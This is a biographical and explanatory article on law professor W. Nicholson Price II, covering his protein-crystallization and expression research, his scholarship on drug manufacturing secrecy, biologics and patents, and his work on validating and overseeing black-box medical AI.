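# W. Nicholson Price II: career and research in health law, innovation and intellectual property

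## Training in biology and law, to 2014

W. Nicholson Price II is a professor of law at the University of Michigan who studies how law shapes biomedical innovation. He teaches and writes on intellectual property, health law and regulation, according to his law school faculty page, *Nicholson Price*. The university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation (IHPI) lists more specific subjects: machine learning in medicine, the regulation of medical algorithms, drug manufacturing, and the role of secrecy and patents in developing new medical technology. He calls the medical use of algorithms whose reasoning nobody can see or follow "black-box medicine". He trained as a biologist before he taught law, and his early papers in scientific journals are mostly about proteins.

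### Degrees, clerkship and research posts

According to his curriculum vitae, *W. Nicholson Price II* (Price, 2025), Price earned a bachelor's degree in biological sciences at Harvard College in 2004. He did the rest of his studies at Columbia, earning a master's degree in 2007, an M.Phil. in 2008, a PhD in biological sciences in 2010 and a JD, the American professional degree in law, in 2011. He worked in both law and science for most of that time. He spent the summers of 2005 and 2006 at the law firm Quinn Emanuel. He was a teaching assistant in a protein biochemistry laboratory in the fall of 2008 and for a course on property law the next spring. His first legal publication, the 2007 student note *Patenting Race*, was about patents on ethnic genetic tests. A second note, in 2010, was about human clones and family law.

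In a March 2019 Columbia Law School interview, *Nicholson Price ’11 on the Careers in Law Teaching Program*, Price said that he was seriously interested in an academic career before he started law school and became more certain while he was there. He singled out Michael Heller's property class, and also remembered Andrzej Rapaczynski on torts (the law of civil wrongs, including medical malpractice), Suzanne Goldberg on civil procedure and Ed Morrison on bankruptcy. He named Heller, Katherine Franke, Philip Hamburger and Hal Edgar as mentors. Columbia's program for future law teachers also gave him a mock job talk, a rehearsal of the research presentation that law schools hear before they hire, which he found especially helpful. His advice to others was mostly to write a lot.

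After his JD, Price clerked in 2011–2012 for Judge Carlos T. Bea of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and eight other western states. According to the Daily Journal's *Carlos T. Bea*, President George W. Bush appointed Bea in 2003, after Bea had spent thirteen years on the San Francisco County Superior Court. An appellate clerk works for one judge, usually for a year, and nearly all of the work is reading and writing because appeals have no witnesses or juries. The clerk reads the parties' briefs and the lower court's record, researches the law, writes the judge a memorandum before the hearing and often helps draft the opinion.

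During the same year Price was a visiting scholar at a consortium on law, science and health policy run by UC Hastings, a law school in San Francisco, and the medical university UCSF. From 2012 to 2014 he was an academic fellow at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, which works on health law, biotechnology and bioethics. Such fellowships pay aspiring law professors while they write the articles on which hiring committees will judge them. Price's articles from these years were still close to laboratory science. In a 2012 article he argued that gene patents would not hinder whole-genome sequencing. Articles from 2013 dealt with incidental findings, the results that a genetic researcher comes across while looking for something else, and with whether there is a duty to search for them. In the spring of 2014 he taught a course on genetics and the law at Harvard. By then he had begun the work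 on drug manufacturing that he continued in his first professorship, in New Hampshire.

### What makes a protein crystallize

Price did his laboratory research in Columbia's department of biological sciences, with the biochemist John F. Hunt and the Northeast Structural Genomics Consortium, a group of laboratories that set out to work out the structures of large numbers of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists study this shape because it largely determines what the protein does and where a drug might attach to it.

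The main way to find a protein's structure was X-ray crystallography. One molecule scatters X-rays far too weakly to measure. In a crystal, a huge number of copies sit in a regular lattice, so their scattering adds up to a pattern of sharp spots, from which a crystallographer can work out where the atoms are. Kirkwood, Hargreaves and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of crystallization data in the Protein Data Bank*, reported that the method had produced 89 percent of the more than 109,000 structures then in the public archive. But most proteins will not form a good crystal. *Computational crystallization* gives a tally for the Protein Structure Initiative, the federal program to which the consortium belonged. Of about 45,000 soluble, purified proteins, about 8,000 crystallized, and only about 5,000 of those led to a structure.

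The consortium's records were more useful for explaining this than the archive of solved structures, because they included proteins that never crystallized. In *Understanding the physical properties that control protein crystallization*, Price, Chen and colleagues (2009) analyzed the results for 679 proteins and combined them with experiments on how firmly the proteins held their fold.

Price, Chen and colleagues concluded that whether a protein crystallizes depends mostly on how much of its surface consists of well-ordered patches that can stick to a neighboring molecule. Overall stability had no strong influence, although one might reasonably expect a sturdy protein to crystallize more readily than one that easily comes undone. Surface patches matter because a crystal holds together only where one molecule touches the next. Some amino acids, such as lysine and glutamate, have long, floppy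 side chains that move freely in solution. To pack against a neighbor, these side chains have to hold still, which takes energy. Packing takes less energy when the surface has less of this freedom, a property chemists call low entropy.

Because the relevant features show up in a protein's sequence, a laboratory could use the result to estimate the odds of success before spending months on experiments. The team also analyzed all the predicted proteins of whole organisms and found substantial differences between human and bacterial proteins. Its stability measurements, however, gave little support to earlier claims that a protein's stability can be inferred from its sequence.

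### Predicting which proteins bacteria will make

Crystallizing a protein requires a large amount of it, which researchers usually make by putting its gene into the bacterium *E. coli*. The cells may make little or none of the protein (poor expression), or make it in clumps that drop out of solution (poor solubility). In *Large-scale experimental studies show unexpected amino acid effects on protein expression* (2011), Price, Handelman and colleagues examined which sequence features are associated with success. Price helped conceive the study, carried out most of the statistical analyses and drafted the manuscript. Ana Bracic, then in the politics department at New York University, helped design the statistics and later wrote with Price about disparities in medicine.

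The data covered 9,644 proteins, 82 percent of them from ordinary bacteria, that the consortium had processed uniformly between 2001 and mid-2008. Researchers read a stained gel to score each protein from 0 to 5 on expression (E) and solubility (S). E reflected how much protein the cells had made, and S reflected how much of it stayed in the liquid after a spin in a centrifuge. The consortium purified a protein only if E multiplied by S was more than 11, and the team used the same threshold to define "usability". Of the proteins, 3,880 were usable, or about 40 percent.

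The team split the set at random. It fitted its models on 7,733 proteins and kept the other 1,911 aside for testing, since a model with many adjustable numbers can fit the accidents of its own data and then fail on anything new. For usability, which is a yes-or-no outcome, it used logistic regression:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ))

Here p is the probability that a protein is usable, and θ is a weighted sum of features of its sequence, such as the fraction of its amino acids that carry an electric charge. The regression finds the weights. The formula converts θ, which can be any number, into a number between 0 and 1. If θ is −0.4, then exp(0.4) is about 1.49 and p is 1/2.49, or about 0.40, which is close to the share of usable proteins in the whole set. For the scores E and S, which have six steps each, the team used a related method that gives the probability that a protein scores at or below each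 step.

The usability model's predictions closely matched the real outcomes for predicted chances of up to about 65 percent, and the model did nearly as well on proteins left out of its training. A laboratory that used it for screening and kept only proteins with a predicted chance above 0.4 could expect a 29 percent higher yield of usable proteins, but would have to discard 54 percent of its candidates. With a cutoff of 0.5, the gain rose to 45 percent, but only a fifth of the candidates remained.

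Electric charge had the largest effect. Proteins rich in aspartate, glutamate and lysine, three of the charged amino acids, tended to express well and stay dissolved. But among these mostly bacterial proteins, more arginine went with lower expression and lower solubility. Both results were unexpected, especially the lower solubility, because arginine has the same positive charge as lysine and is the most hydrophilic amino acid on the standard scale.

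Rare codons were an obvious possible explanation for arginine's effects. Cells read genes in three-letter words called codons, and several codons stand for arginine, some of which are rare in *E. coli* and slow the cell down. Price and colleagues therefore counted the arginines with rare and common codons separately. Those with rare codons lowered expression much more, but those with common codons lowered it too. Common-codon arginines had no significant effect on solubility, whereas lysine clearly improved it. The team concluded that something about arginine itself probably contributed. That seems fair, though the solubility result shows the absence of an expected benefit more than a proven harm. In the human proteins, arginine was associated with better solubility, about a quarter as strongly as lysine.

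The team also warned that these correlations might not be causal, since evolution may have selected two properties together without either one producing the other. Arginine, for example, is unusually common on surfaces where proteins naturally bind to a partner. Inside *E. coli* the partner is missing, and the bare surface may cause clumping. A high arginine count might then only indicate such a surface, and swapping a single arginine for a lysine would do little to reduce the clumping. The team proposed such swaps as experiments but said the outcome was uncertain.

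In both papers, almost every feature that made a protein more usable also made it less likely to crystallize, which was bad news for the consortium. Lysine and glutamate keep a protein dissolved, but they are also flexible residues that interfere with forming a lattice. More than a decade later, the group made use of this trade-off by replacing lysines with arginines in bulk to get crystals, as described in *Systematic enhancement of protein crystallization efficiency by bulk lysine-to-arginine (KR) substitution* (Banayan, Loughlin and colleagues, 2023), which Price and Hunt co-wrote.

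Any connection between this work and Price's later criticism of medical algorithms is an inference. The 2011 paper criticizes earlier solubility predictors that were reasonably accurate but used methods so sophisticated that it was hard to learn anything general from them, and anybody could inspect the weights of the team's own model. But when Price described his path into law teaching in the 2019 interview, he talked about professors and courses and did not mention the data mining.

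The research also led to patent filings. An international application filed in February 2011, PCT/US2011/024251, covers ways to change a protein's expression and solubility. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Targeted Mutagenesis and Codon Selection Techniques* describes an algorithm that identifies genes with poorly chosen codons, which the user then replaces with better ones without altering the protein. Columbia's page names only Hunt, as lead inventor, but Price lists the application among his own patents and applications, "with John Hunt et al." Price is a named inventor on a US patent for a separate invention, a way to design protein surfaces that crystallize (Naumov, Price and colleagues, 2019, *Engineering surface epitopes to improve protein crystallization*). Columbia owns that patent. The first filing behind it dates from April 2010, according to the European Patent Office's 2014 record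 of the same title, and the US patent issued in May 2019, when Price was teaching patent law at Michigan.

### Patents, trade secrets, premarket review and the standard of care

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention. The government grants it in return for a public explanation of how the invention works, and in the United States it generally lasts twenty years from filing. Anyone may read Columbia's crystallization patent and learn the method, but they need Columbia's permission to use it while the patent is in force.

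A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. The protection has no fixed term, but it does not apply against a competitor who works out the same information independently. Because a patent requires publication, a company usually has to choose between patenting a given piece of knowledge and keeping it secret.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and medical devices, including some software. Premarket review is its check of a product before anyone may sell it. The maker of a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. For devices, the depth of review depends on the risk, and many simple devices are exempt.

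A patient who sues a physician for malpractice usually alleges negligence, and must show that the physician fell short of the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent physician would do in the circumstances. Courts determine this largely from the expert testimony of other physicians. A bad outcome alone does not prove a breach, because careful treatment can also fail.

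## New Hampshire, Michigan, and research on drug manufacturing and secrecy

Price's first professorship was at the University of New Hampshire School of Law. He was an assistant professor there when *Generic Entry Jujitsu*, his short article on drug quality, came out in summer 2014, and he still had the title in March 2015. He later moved to the University of Michigan Law School, where he was an assistant professor when Columbia Law School interviewed him in March 2019. By April 2020, when the *Columbia Law Review* published his essay *The Cost of Novelty*, he was a full professor. Columbia listed his teaching subjects as patents, health law and innovation in the life sciences.

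In his first large project as a legal scholar, Price studied why many drug companies that work hard to discover new drugs still make them in plants that have hardly changed in decades.

### Why drug makers keep old factories

Price finished a draft of *Making Do in Making Drugs* while he was a fellow at Harvard, and the *Boston College Law Review* published it in March 2014. He gave the main cost figures in a short piece for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Problems of Innovation-Deficient Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2013). Large research-based drug companies spend about 26 percent of their revenue on manufacturing, roughly twice what they spend on research and development. Generic companies spend 52 percent on average. The industry spends about $200 billion a year on making drugs, and 7 to 16 percent of the product fails testing and is never sold.

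It is less certain how much of the money is wasted. In a blog summary of the article, *Drug manufacturing's innovation problem* (2013), Price wrote of tens of billions of dollars in waste a year. Based on a study of drug plants and FDA monitoring, business-school researchers Jackson Nickerson and Jeffrey Macher thought the waste could exceed $50 billion a year, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Pharmaceutical industry wastes $50 billion a year due to inefficient manufacturing*.

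Manufacturing problems affect patients through drug recalls and shortages. FDA inspectors found rusty tools in sterile areas, leaking ceilings and mold. In 2011 there were more than 2,000 drug recalls, most of them because of contamination or other manufacturing problems. Sterile injected drugs made up 73 percent of that year's shortages, and poor manufacturing quality directly caused 56 percent of those.

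Price's explanation starts with FDA approval, which covers both a drug and its manufacturing process. Under a 2004 FDA rule, a company that changes its process must assess whether the change affects the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. It can report some changes once a year and others when it ships the product. For riskier changes, it must file at least 30 days before shipping or wait for the agency's approval. A company that keeps its old process avoids these steps. Price added that the industry had got used to leaving approved procedures alone.

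A company might accept the paperwork if a better process earned it enough. Patents are the usual way to secure that reward, but patents on manufacturing processes are hard to enforce because a rival can use the process inside its own plant, and the finished tablet seldom shows which process made it. Companies therefore tend to keep their methods secret. Secrecy encourages some innovation, since a secret improvement still saves its owner money, but other companies cannot learn from the improvement or build on it, so the field as a whole does not advance.

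Price proposed that the FDA could lower the barriers to changing a manufacturing process. It could also grant temporary market exclusivity for manufacturing innovations, in a system parallel to patents. This would be practical because the agency already has each company's manufacturing details on file. However, exclusivity would delay the spread of good methods for as long as it lasted. Alternatively, the FDA could require companies to disclose their methods, which would make manufacturing patents worth having because patent holders could see who was infringing.

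Price did not expect much from stricter enforcement. He wrote in *Generic Entry Jujitsu* that the FDA inspected plants only every two and a half years on average, and overseas plants every seven to thirteen. Closing a bad plant can also create a shortage, so the agency must be cautious about using its strongest threat. FDA officials had suggested publishing quality grades instead, but Price doubted that buyers would respond, partly because hospitals choose injected drugs and patients never see the package.

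In that article, Price suggested using the competition between brand-name and generic companies. A brand-name company could promise on the label that the amount of active ingredient would vary by no more than, say, 2 percent instead of the usual 10. Since a generic drug must carry the same label, its maker would have to meet the same standard to win approval.

A brand-name company could use this to keep generics out. Price acknowledged that monopoly prices might last longer and that fewer generic makers might enter. He answered that the company would get this advantage only by proving it could make the drug better, and that the generics that did enter would still compete on price. Whether patients would gain overall depends on how much the extra precision is worth to them. Price expected fewer recalls and shortages, but called the benefit of steadier doses more speculative.

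The FDA loosened its rules slightly in March 2014, the month *Making Do* came out, with guidance that let companies wait until their annual reports to disclose more changes. According to PharmTech's *Making Manufacturing Modernization Easier*, the list of these changes was fairly limited, and companies found it inconsistent and confusing. The agency has also promoted continuous manufacturing, in which ingredients flow through the plant without stopping between batches. Generic makers have been slow to adopt it, and Citeline's *Why Advanced Manufacturing Technologies Haven't Prevented Drug Shortages* gave money as the reason. This fits Price's view that the incentives are too weak. But a company that has to match Indian and Chinese prices may be unable to afford a new plant, regardless of any changes to patents and secrecy.

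### How regulation protects secrets

Price returned to the disclosure idea in *Regulating Secrecy* (2015), which the *Washington Law Review* published in 2016. This time he considered regulated industries in general, not just drug factories.

In an ordinary market, a trade secret gives limited protection because a competitor may find another method that works equally well. But according to Price's abstract, inventing around a product or process becomes much harder once a regulator has defined it. A generic drug maker, for example, has to sell the same drug and cannot substitute a different compound that works as well.

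Regulation strengthens patents in the same way, but Price saw a problem only with secrets, which stay hidden and have no fixed term. The extra protection gives companies in regulated industries another reason to prefer secrecy. Price named drugs, medical devices and pesticides as industries where this can happen and where disclosure matters most to the public.

He proposed that regulators require disclosure themselves. He thought they would get better information than the patent office does, because companies have strong reasons to be honest with an agency that controls their access to the market, and the agency has the expertise to understand what they submit. He also expected side benefits, including outside scrutiny of the products and easier movement of workers between firms.

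But a company that must publish its methods has less reason to pay for new ones. Price had answered this in a March 2015 blog post, also titled *Regulating Secrecy*, written for a Yale conference. A regulator could combine disclosure with regulatory exclusivity, a period in which the agency itself keeps competitors out. This replaces an advantage of unknown length with one of fixed length, which seems a reasonable trade. But if the period is too short, companies will invest less, and if it is too long, competitors will be no better off than under secrecy.

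Others have continued with the subject, including Morten (2023), whose *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* discusses technical information, some of it about product safety, that federal agencies keep secret.

### Biologics after the patents expire

Working with Arti Rai of Duke Law School, Price developed the argument most fully for biologics, which are drugs produced by living cells. Most are proteins, far larger than ordinary drug molecules. A chemist can make an exact copy of aspirin by any method that works, but a protein drug depends on the cells that make it and on how the company grows them and purifies the product. Price knew from his laboratory work with *E. coli* how unpredictable this can be.

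Congress tried to create competition for biologic drugs with the Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act of 2010, which set up a shorter route to approval for biosimilars, close copies of a biologic already on the market. In *Are Trade Secrets Delaying Biosimilars?*, published in *Science* in April 2015, Price and Rai (2015) discussed the FDA's approval of a biosimilar of filgrastim (Neupogen), a drug for the shortage of white blood cells that chemotherapy can cause. They called the approval a step forward, but pointed out that it came five years after the act and that economists expected biosimilars to lower prices only modestly even by 2020.

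Price and Rai made the full argument in *Manufacturing Barriers to Biologics Competition and Innovation* (2016). When the patent on a protein drug expires, a competitor can learn the protein's sequence from it, but the patent need not cover the cell line and growing conditions that the original company now uses. The competitor has to develop its own process and then show the FDA that the result is highly similar to the original, whose characteristics depend on the secret process. Price and Rai concluded that, because the secret never expires, the barrier to competition can last indefinitely. They also thought that secrecy holds back basic research into how biologics work and how best to make them.

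Price and Rai argued that disclosure would help even though much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced staff know how to run the process but could not easily write it down. The FDA already requires the original company to submit its manufacturing details, so the company has had to put this knowledge into writing, in a form that is likely to be accurate and useful. The difficulty is getting the company to release it.

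For that, they proposed incentives for disclosure. This deals with the complaint that forced disclosure would punish companies for investing, but it could be expensive. A company that expects its secret to delay competitors for many years will want a reward worth about as much as the delay, and patients and insurers would probably pay for it.

Price and Rai called secrecy the key cause of the problem, but it may matter less than they thought. *The Case for Disclosure of Biologics Manufacturing Information* (2019) also favored disclosure, but attributed the lack of competition to many causes and expected no quick fix. Competition was still scant, and prices had not fallen by anything near the 80 to 90 percent usual with generic drugs. Heled (2025), in *A Generation Lost*, blamed structural problems in the 2010 act itself and estimated their cost at many billions of dollars.

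Patents have also proved a larger obstacle than the argument about secrecy suggests. In *The Puzzle of Biologics Manufacturing Platform Patents* (2025), Jeferson, Price, Rai and two other colleagues reported that most of the patents original companies assert in lawsuits against makers of biosimilars cover manufacturing processes. In *Making Do*, Price had described such patents as hard to enforce. Biologics may be an exception because the 2010 act has a procedure in which the biosimilar's maker shows the original company how it makes its product.

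A 2021 article published by the Petrie-Flom Center defended manufacturing patents as a class, arguing that biologics are more intricate than ordinary drugs and contain more inventions to reward, though it accepted that some of the patents are indefensible. By 2025, Congress and federal agencies had proposals before them to examine such patents more closely or make them harder to enforce.

### New but no better

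In *The Cost of Novelty*, Price distinguishes "deepening" innovation, which means learning more about an existing technology, from "differentiating" innovation, a small change to the technology, and "exploring" innovation, a large one. With the EpiPen, a spring-loaded injector for severe allergic reactions, a company could deepen by looking for a cheaper way to manufacture it, differentiate by adding a second safety cap, or explore by redesigning it so that people stop injecting their own thumbs by mistake. Any of these might be best for society, but Price objects that patent law favors the extra cap and the redesign over cheaper manufacturing, regardless of which is best.

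Patent law encourages variations that are no better than existing products, because an invention must be new and not obvious to get a patent but need not be an improvement. Existing patents add to the effect, since a competitor can avoid paying for a license by making its product slightly different. In most markets this does little harm because customers ignore the useless variations. It does more harm in medicine, where patients can rarely judge how good a drug is, and the doctor who chooses it and the insurer who pays for it have their own interests.

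Price's clearest example is the insulin pump. Until 2001, pumps used a standard connector, and several companies sold the disposable sets that attach to it. In 1999 a new competitor began aggressively marketing its own compatible sets. Two years later Medtronic, the dominant pump maker, introduced a line with its own patented connector, and far fewer companies could supply sets for it. Other makers then developed their own incompatible systems. No flaw in the old connector explained the change, and many pumps still used it. Patients who switch between systems may need new training, and the risk of medical error rises.

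Drugs have a similar problem. When AstraZeneca was about to lose its patent on the acid-reflux drug Prilosec, it isolated one of the two mirror-image forms of the molecule and patented that as Nexium, which seems to work little better. Each new drug also needs its own clinical trials, so doctors end up knowing less about each of several similar drugs than they might have known about one. Price relied on a 1987 industry survey for the cost of working around a patent. The survey found that patents made a new drug 40 percent more expensive to imitate, though Price admitted that the numbers are old.

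The cholesterol drug Crestor fits his argument less neatly. At least five companies had given up on compounds with a similar core because they looked unpromising. This made a compound that worked less obvious as an invention, and so easier to patent. Price accepted that without patents we would not have learned that it worked. He also accepted that similar drugs can compete on price and suit different patients. But he asked policymakers to consider the drawbacks as well, and he doubted that anyone could calculate the balance exactly.

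In his view, the FDA and insurers make the problem worse because both find familiar technology easier to deal with. A company does best with a product that is new enough to patent but otherwise much like the old one. His main proposal within patent law was a stricter obviousness test for drugs.

Benjamin Roin, another patent scholar, had argued nearly the reverse, that the existing tests already stop companies from developing promising compounds because known chemicals cannot get a strong patent. Price largely conceded the point. He argued that a stricter test would discourage trivial variations but would not help research on known compounds, which would need grants or some other reward. He responded to the worry about losing price competition by suggesting that similar drugs could still have patents, but with the same expiry date as the first drug of their kind.

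He also considered requiring companies to prove that a new drug is better before the FDA approves it. He saw serious difficulties, including that the FDA probably lacks the legal authority to require this. A milder version would leave the approval standard unchanged but let a company enforce its patent only if the FDA certified an improvement. The law already has a similar rule for biologics, under which a company gets a new period of FDA exclusivity for a modified version only if the change affects safety, purity or potency.

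Insurers could also refuse to pay extra for new drugs that show no clinical improvement over existing treatments. Germany limits the prices of such drugs, and they have been much more likely to leave the German market than drugs that do show an improvement. When Price wrote, American law barred Medicare from negotiating drug prices centrally. Congress changed this in 2022 for a limited number of drugs.

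## Black-box medicine and the oversight of medical AI, from 2015

At New Hampshire, Price wrote about medical algorithms during the same years he wrote about secret drug-making processes. A drug company can explain its process but chooses not to, whereas even the programmer of some medical algorithms cannot explain how the software gets from a patient's data to its advice. An order to disclose such an algorithm would therefore not be enough to let anyone check it. Price has spent more than a decade asking who could check these algorithms. He first looked to independent companies, later added hospitals and insurers, and has come to expect little from individual doctors.

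### Patterns that nobody can explain

In *Black-Box Medicine* (2015), Price used the term for algorithms that are opaque by nature, not those that are opaque only because a company hides them. He contrasted black-box medicine with "explicit" personalized medicine, in which doctors adjust treatment based on a relationship that researchers have identified and tested. His examples of explicit medicine include warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too high a dose can cause heavy bleeding, and the right dose depends partly on how fast the patient breaks the drug down. Researchers found two relevant genes, and a calculator that combines these with ordinary clinical facts can account for 53 percent of the variation in patients' response.

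Such rules require a relationship simple enough for someone to spot and then test in a clinical trial, but many biological relationships involve dozens of interacting variables. Price compared the two approaches to recommendation services. At the music service Pandora, experts label songs by traits such as major or minor key, and the service suggests songs that share those traits. Netflix compares a customer's ratings with other customers' and can recommend a film without anyone knowing why people with those tastes like it. In Price's invented medical equivalent, a model finds that young men with schizophrenia and certain genetic markers do better in therapy if they also take low doses of caffeine. Doctors could use the result, provided it was right, without knowing the reason for it, which researchers might find later.

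Price described two degrees of opacity. An artificial neural network adjusts its internal connections during training, and nobody can state the rule that the finished network applies. He likened this to an experienced radiologist who can tell a tumor from a harmless shadow but cannot say how. Other methods let the programmer list every factor and its weight, but a relationship among fifty factors is still too complicated to understand.

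Doctors normally trust a treatment because scientists understand it, because it did well in trials, or because later experience confirmed the results. Scientists can't understand a black box in this way, and trials are difficult because its advice is tailored to profiles that few patients share. Price noted that researchers could still test an algorithm as a whole by comparing patients treated on its advice with patients given the usual care. He also worried that a model might fit the quirks of its own data, a problem his protein team had guarded against.

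The developer has financial reasons not to disprove its own product. Price thought the FDA lacked the expertise and resources to reproduce a company's results and could at most check that the company had used sound methods. He therefore favored validation by other private companies. If several firms using different methods arrive at the same recommendations, those recommendations are less likely to result from a fluke in one firm's method. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all used the same patient records, because any errors in the records could affect every firm's results.

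Neither patents nor secrecy rewards developers for this kind of checking. A patent requires a full description, which the developer of a black box may be unable to give, and Supreme Court decisions in 2012 and 2014 made patents on diagnostic methods and software harder to get. A company has a better chance of getting a patent if it ties a test to a particular drug, so patent law steers developers toward simpler tests. Secrecy protects the algorithm but keeps outsiders from validating it and splits the data among companies. Price's example was Myriad Genetics, which built a large private database while it held patents on two breast-cancer genes. Variants of unknown significance appeared in 3 percent of its samples, compared with 20 to 30 percent for its competitors. Price considered remedies including grants, FDA exclusivity like that he had proposed for drug manufacturing, and large public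 datasets that any developer could use.

### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders who want to verify an algorithm need patient data, and patients may not want them to have it. Removing names does not fully solve this, because a detailed health record can often still be linked to a known person. In *Privacy and Accountability in Black-Box Medicine* (2016), Price and Roger Ford, a colleague from New Hampshire, proposed three safeguards: legal limits on how companies collect, use and disclose patient information; independent gatekeepers to control what passes between developers and verifiers; and security rules to guard against leaks. With a gatekeeper, an outside team could test an algorithm without the records becoming public, though the gatekeeper would need funding. *A Comment on Privacy and Accountability in Black-Box Medicine* praised the article for weighing costs against benefits, and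 warned that anxious governments often regulate without doing so.

Price turned to the FDA in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017). He asked how we can know that an insulin dose recommended by an opaque algorithm is correct. Premarket review can establish this only for the version that the agency examined. Developers can improve software whenever new data arrive, but if every significant change needs another filing, they have a reason to leave an outdated version on the market, much as drug companies keep old factories to avoid new filings.

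Price wanted developers to disclose information about their algorithms so that hospitals, physicians and insurers could add their own evaluations to the FDA's. For example, a hospital could compare the recommended insulin doses with its patients' blood sugar, and an insurer could compare results across hospitals before deciding what to pay for. The FDA would mediate among these parties without dominating the industry.

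But by Price's own account, these parties lack expertise as well as information, and disclosure provides only the information. He partly addressed this problem in *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (2017), arguing that doctors and hospitals are badly placed to judge whether an algorithm is accurate but can find out whether its developer is competent and whether anyone independent has validated it. In a 2018 article in *Science Translational Medicine*, he set out three stages of validation, which Medical Xpress summarized in *Law professor suggests a way to validate and integrate deep learning medical systems* (2018) as sound development on high-quality data, tests on independent data, and performance standards that hold up in real-world use.

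### From the cancer center to the clinic

An algorithm can pass tests at one hospital and still give bad advice at another. Price called this contextual bias in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019). Developers usually train medical AI at academic medical centers and other leading hospitals, which have the best records. Price argued that FDA approval, malpractice law and insurers' payment rules reinforce this practice. Contextual bias matters because a main attraction of medical AI is that it could bring specialist knowledge to places without specialists.

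In his example, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer center, may reasonably prescribe a powerful mix of chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses are on hand if something goes wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, these drugs save five more than a milder treatment would but cause a life-threatening reaction in 20. If the center rescues 19 of the 20, the stronger drugs still save more patients overall. A small clinic that could rescue only ten would lose more patients than it gained. Software trained only on the center's records would recommend the stronger drugs in both places.

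This can happen even if the center's care is excellent and its records are accurate. It differs from the better-known kind of bias in which an algorithm reproduces unfairness already in its data. One widely used tool, for instance, used predicted costs to measure patients' health risk, although the health system spends less on Black patients than on comparable white patients.

Price accepted the comparison with doctors, who also train at leading hospitals and then work elsewhere, but he thought AI was more deceptive because people expect it to adjust to local conditions and cannot see when it fails to. He did not think doctors could reliably catch the errors, because they may lack the knowledge or the incentive, and the places that need AI most may have no well-trained doctor. He also thought warning labels would not help much, since users would probably ignore them and a small clinic that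 obeyed them would have to do without the tool.

He preferred public spending on data from many kinds of hospitals and a rule requiring developers to show that their software works across them. He also warned against holding back imperfect tools that would still help underserved patients.

In 2019 Price could not point to a real case of the harm he predicted. By 2026 he could cite studies showing that skin-disease software did worse on some skin colors and that tools for predicting which hospital patients will deteriorate were more accurate at some hospitals than at others. These studies support the part of his argument about differences between patients, but they are weaker evidence for his chemotherapy example, in which the hospitals differ in staff and equipment.

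### Why adding a person may not help

When regulators distrust an algorithm, they often require a person to approve or correct its output. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Price argued that this alone does not make a system safe. The three law professors disagreed about algorithms in general. In a footnote, Crootof called Price's view of medical AI "Pollyannaish, techno-utopian", and Price attributed the opposing view to a "skeptical, progress-hating monster". They took no joint position on which decisions to leave to machines.

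They named the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Software is fast and consistent but handles unusual cases badly, while people are flexible, so a regulator assumes that combining them will give the strengths of both. The combination may instead have the weaknesses of both. People tend to defer to machines, approve results without really checking them, and lose skills they no longer practice. It is also odd to ask a person to supervise a system that was installed because it was supposed to do better than people.

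One of their examples is the USS John McCain, a US Navy destroyer that collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let different stations take over the steering. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the system.

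A human reviewer can still make a large difference. Michigan once used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93 percent of the accusations it made without human involvement were wrong. When a human reviewer was involved, 44 percent were wrong, which is still a very high error rate.

Crootof and colleagues wanted regulators to decide first what the person is for. They listed nine possible roles, and one person may have several of them:

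- Corrective: fix errors, adjust the output to the case at hand, or counter bias.
- Resilience: take over or stop the system in an emergency.
- Justificatory: give reasons for the decision.
- Dignitary: protect the dignity of the people it affects.
- Accountability: bear the liability or blame.
- Stand-in: show that somebody has done something, or represent other people and human values.
- Friction: slow the process down.
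- Warm body: preserve a human job.
- Interface: help users deal with the system.

Software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A doctor whose role is to correct the software should notice when a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. That takes time with the patient and some idea of what the software assumes, neither of which a doctor needs if they are there only to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommended regulating the whole system, including its design, the people and the organization around it, as regulators already do for railroads and nuclear reactors.

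Price applied the argument to doctors in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), citing growing evidence that they are poorly prepared for this responsibility. In Michigan Law's summary of his view, doctors are often unavailable, ineffective or both. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants policymakers to rely on them less.

Others would rather equip doctors to oversee AI. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen named four conditions for useful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A clinic without a doctor cannot meet these conditions, though a large hospital might, so their approach does not answer Price's concern about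 the places where AI could help most.

A hospital that wanted to find out whether doctors improve the results would need to record what the software advised and what the doctor then did. The final diagnosis alone does not show whether the doctor caught an error or overruled a correct answer. *Capturing the Clinician-Artificial Intelligence Interaction*, a recent article listed on Price's Michigan Law page, calls such a record a "missing prerequisite" for human-centered AI.

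### Monitoring and current FDA policy

In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026), Price focused on products already on the market. The FDA had authorized more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues reported in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) that radiology accounted for about 76 percent of such devices and that hospitals use many of them with little monitoring. Even software that never changes can become less accurate as patients and treatments change. When the coronavirus pandemic began, tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate because hospitals suddenly had a different mix of patients.

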